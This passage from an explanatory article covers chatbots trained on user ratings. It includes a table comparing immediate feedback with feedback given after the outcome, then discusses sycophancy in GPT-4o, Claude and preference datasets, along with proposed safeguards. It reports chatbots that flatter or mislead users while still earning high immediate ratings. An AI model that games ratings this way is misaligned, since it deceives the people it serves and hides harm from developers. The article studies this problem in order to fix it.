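| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
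| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who ran an A/B test on immediate satisfaction ratings alone would have seen no meaningful difference between a chatbot that served people well and one that misled them. Training used simulated outcomes, which avoids waiting for real ones. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as nothing the chatbot says can influence it. However, the outcome in this study is unusually easy to judge, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't.

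Delayed feedback helps only if users eventually discover the harm. In the Claude data, people who regretted a message they had sent gave low ratings, but those who had adopted a false belief mostly went on believing it. The choice of outcome also matters. Daily return would have been a poor measure for GPT-4o, because users reportedly were more likely to come back daily to the flattering version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a study by OpenAI and MIT in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

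### The case for using ratings anyway

User ratings contain information that developers would otherwise miss. OpenAI defends its thumbs data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it gives no figures, and BlenderBot's users often flagged acceptable responses. Still, within days of the GPT-4o release, users' reactions helped expose a fault that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

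Replacing users with annotators wouldn't remove the bias either. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF favoured validating responses slightly more than Chatbot Arena's voters did overall, but much less when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The preference almost disappeared in Community Alignment, so the instructions and the choice of annotators seem to matter.

Research from 2026 favours using feedback with more safeguards. At Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correcting. The win-rate limit for Meta's social chatbots is another safeguard. *Who's in Charge?* warns that training preference models on Claude users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could create bad incentives, and proposes learning from long-term outcomes and having chatbots check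 in with users periodically. The researchers' recommendations and the one team's practice don't commit any company to a policy on user feedback.
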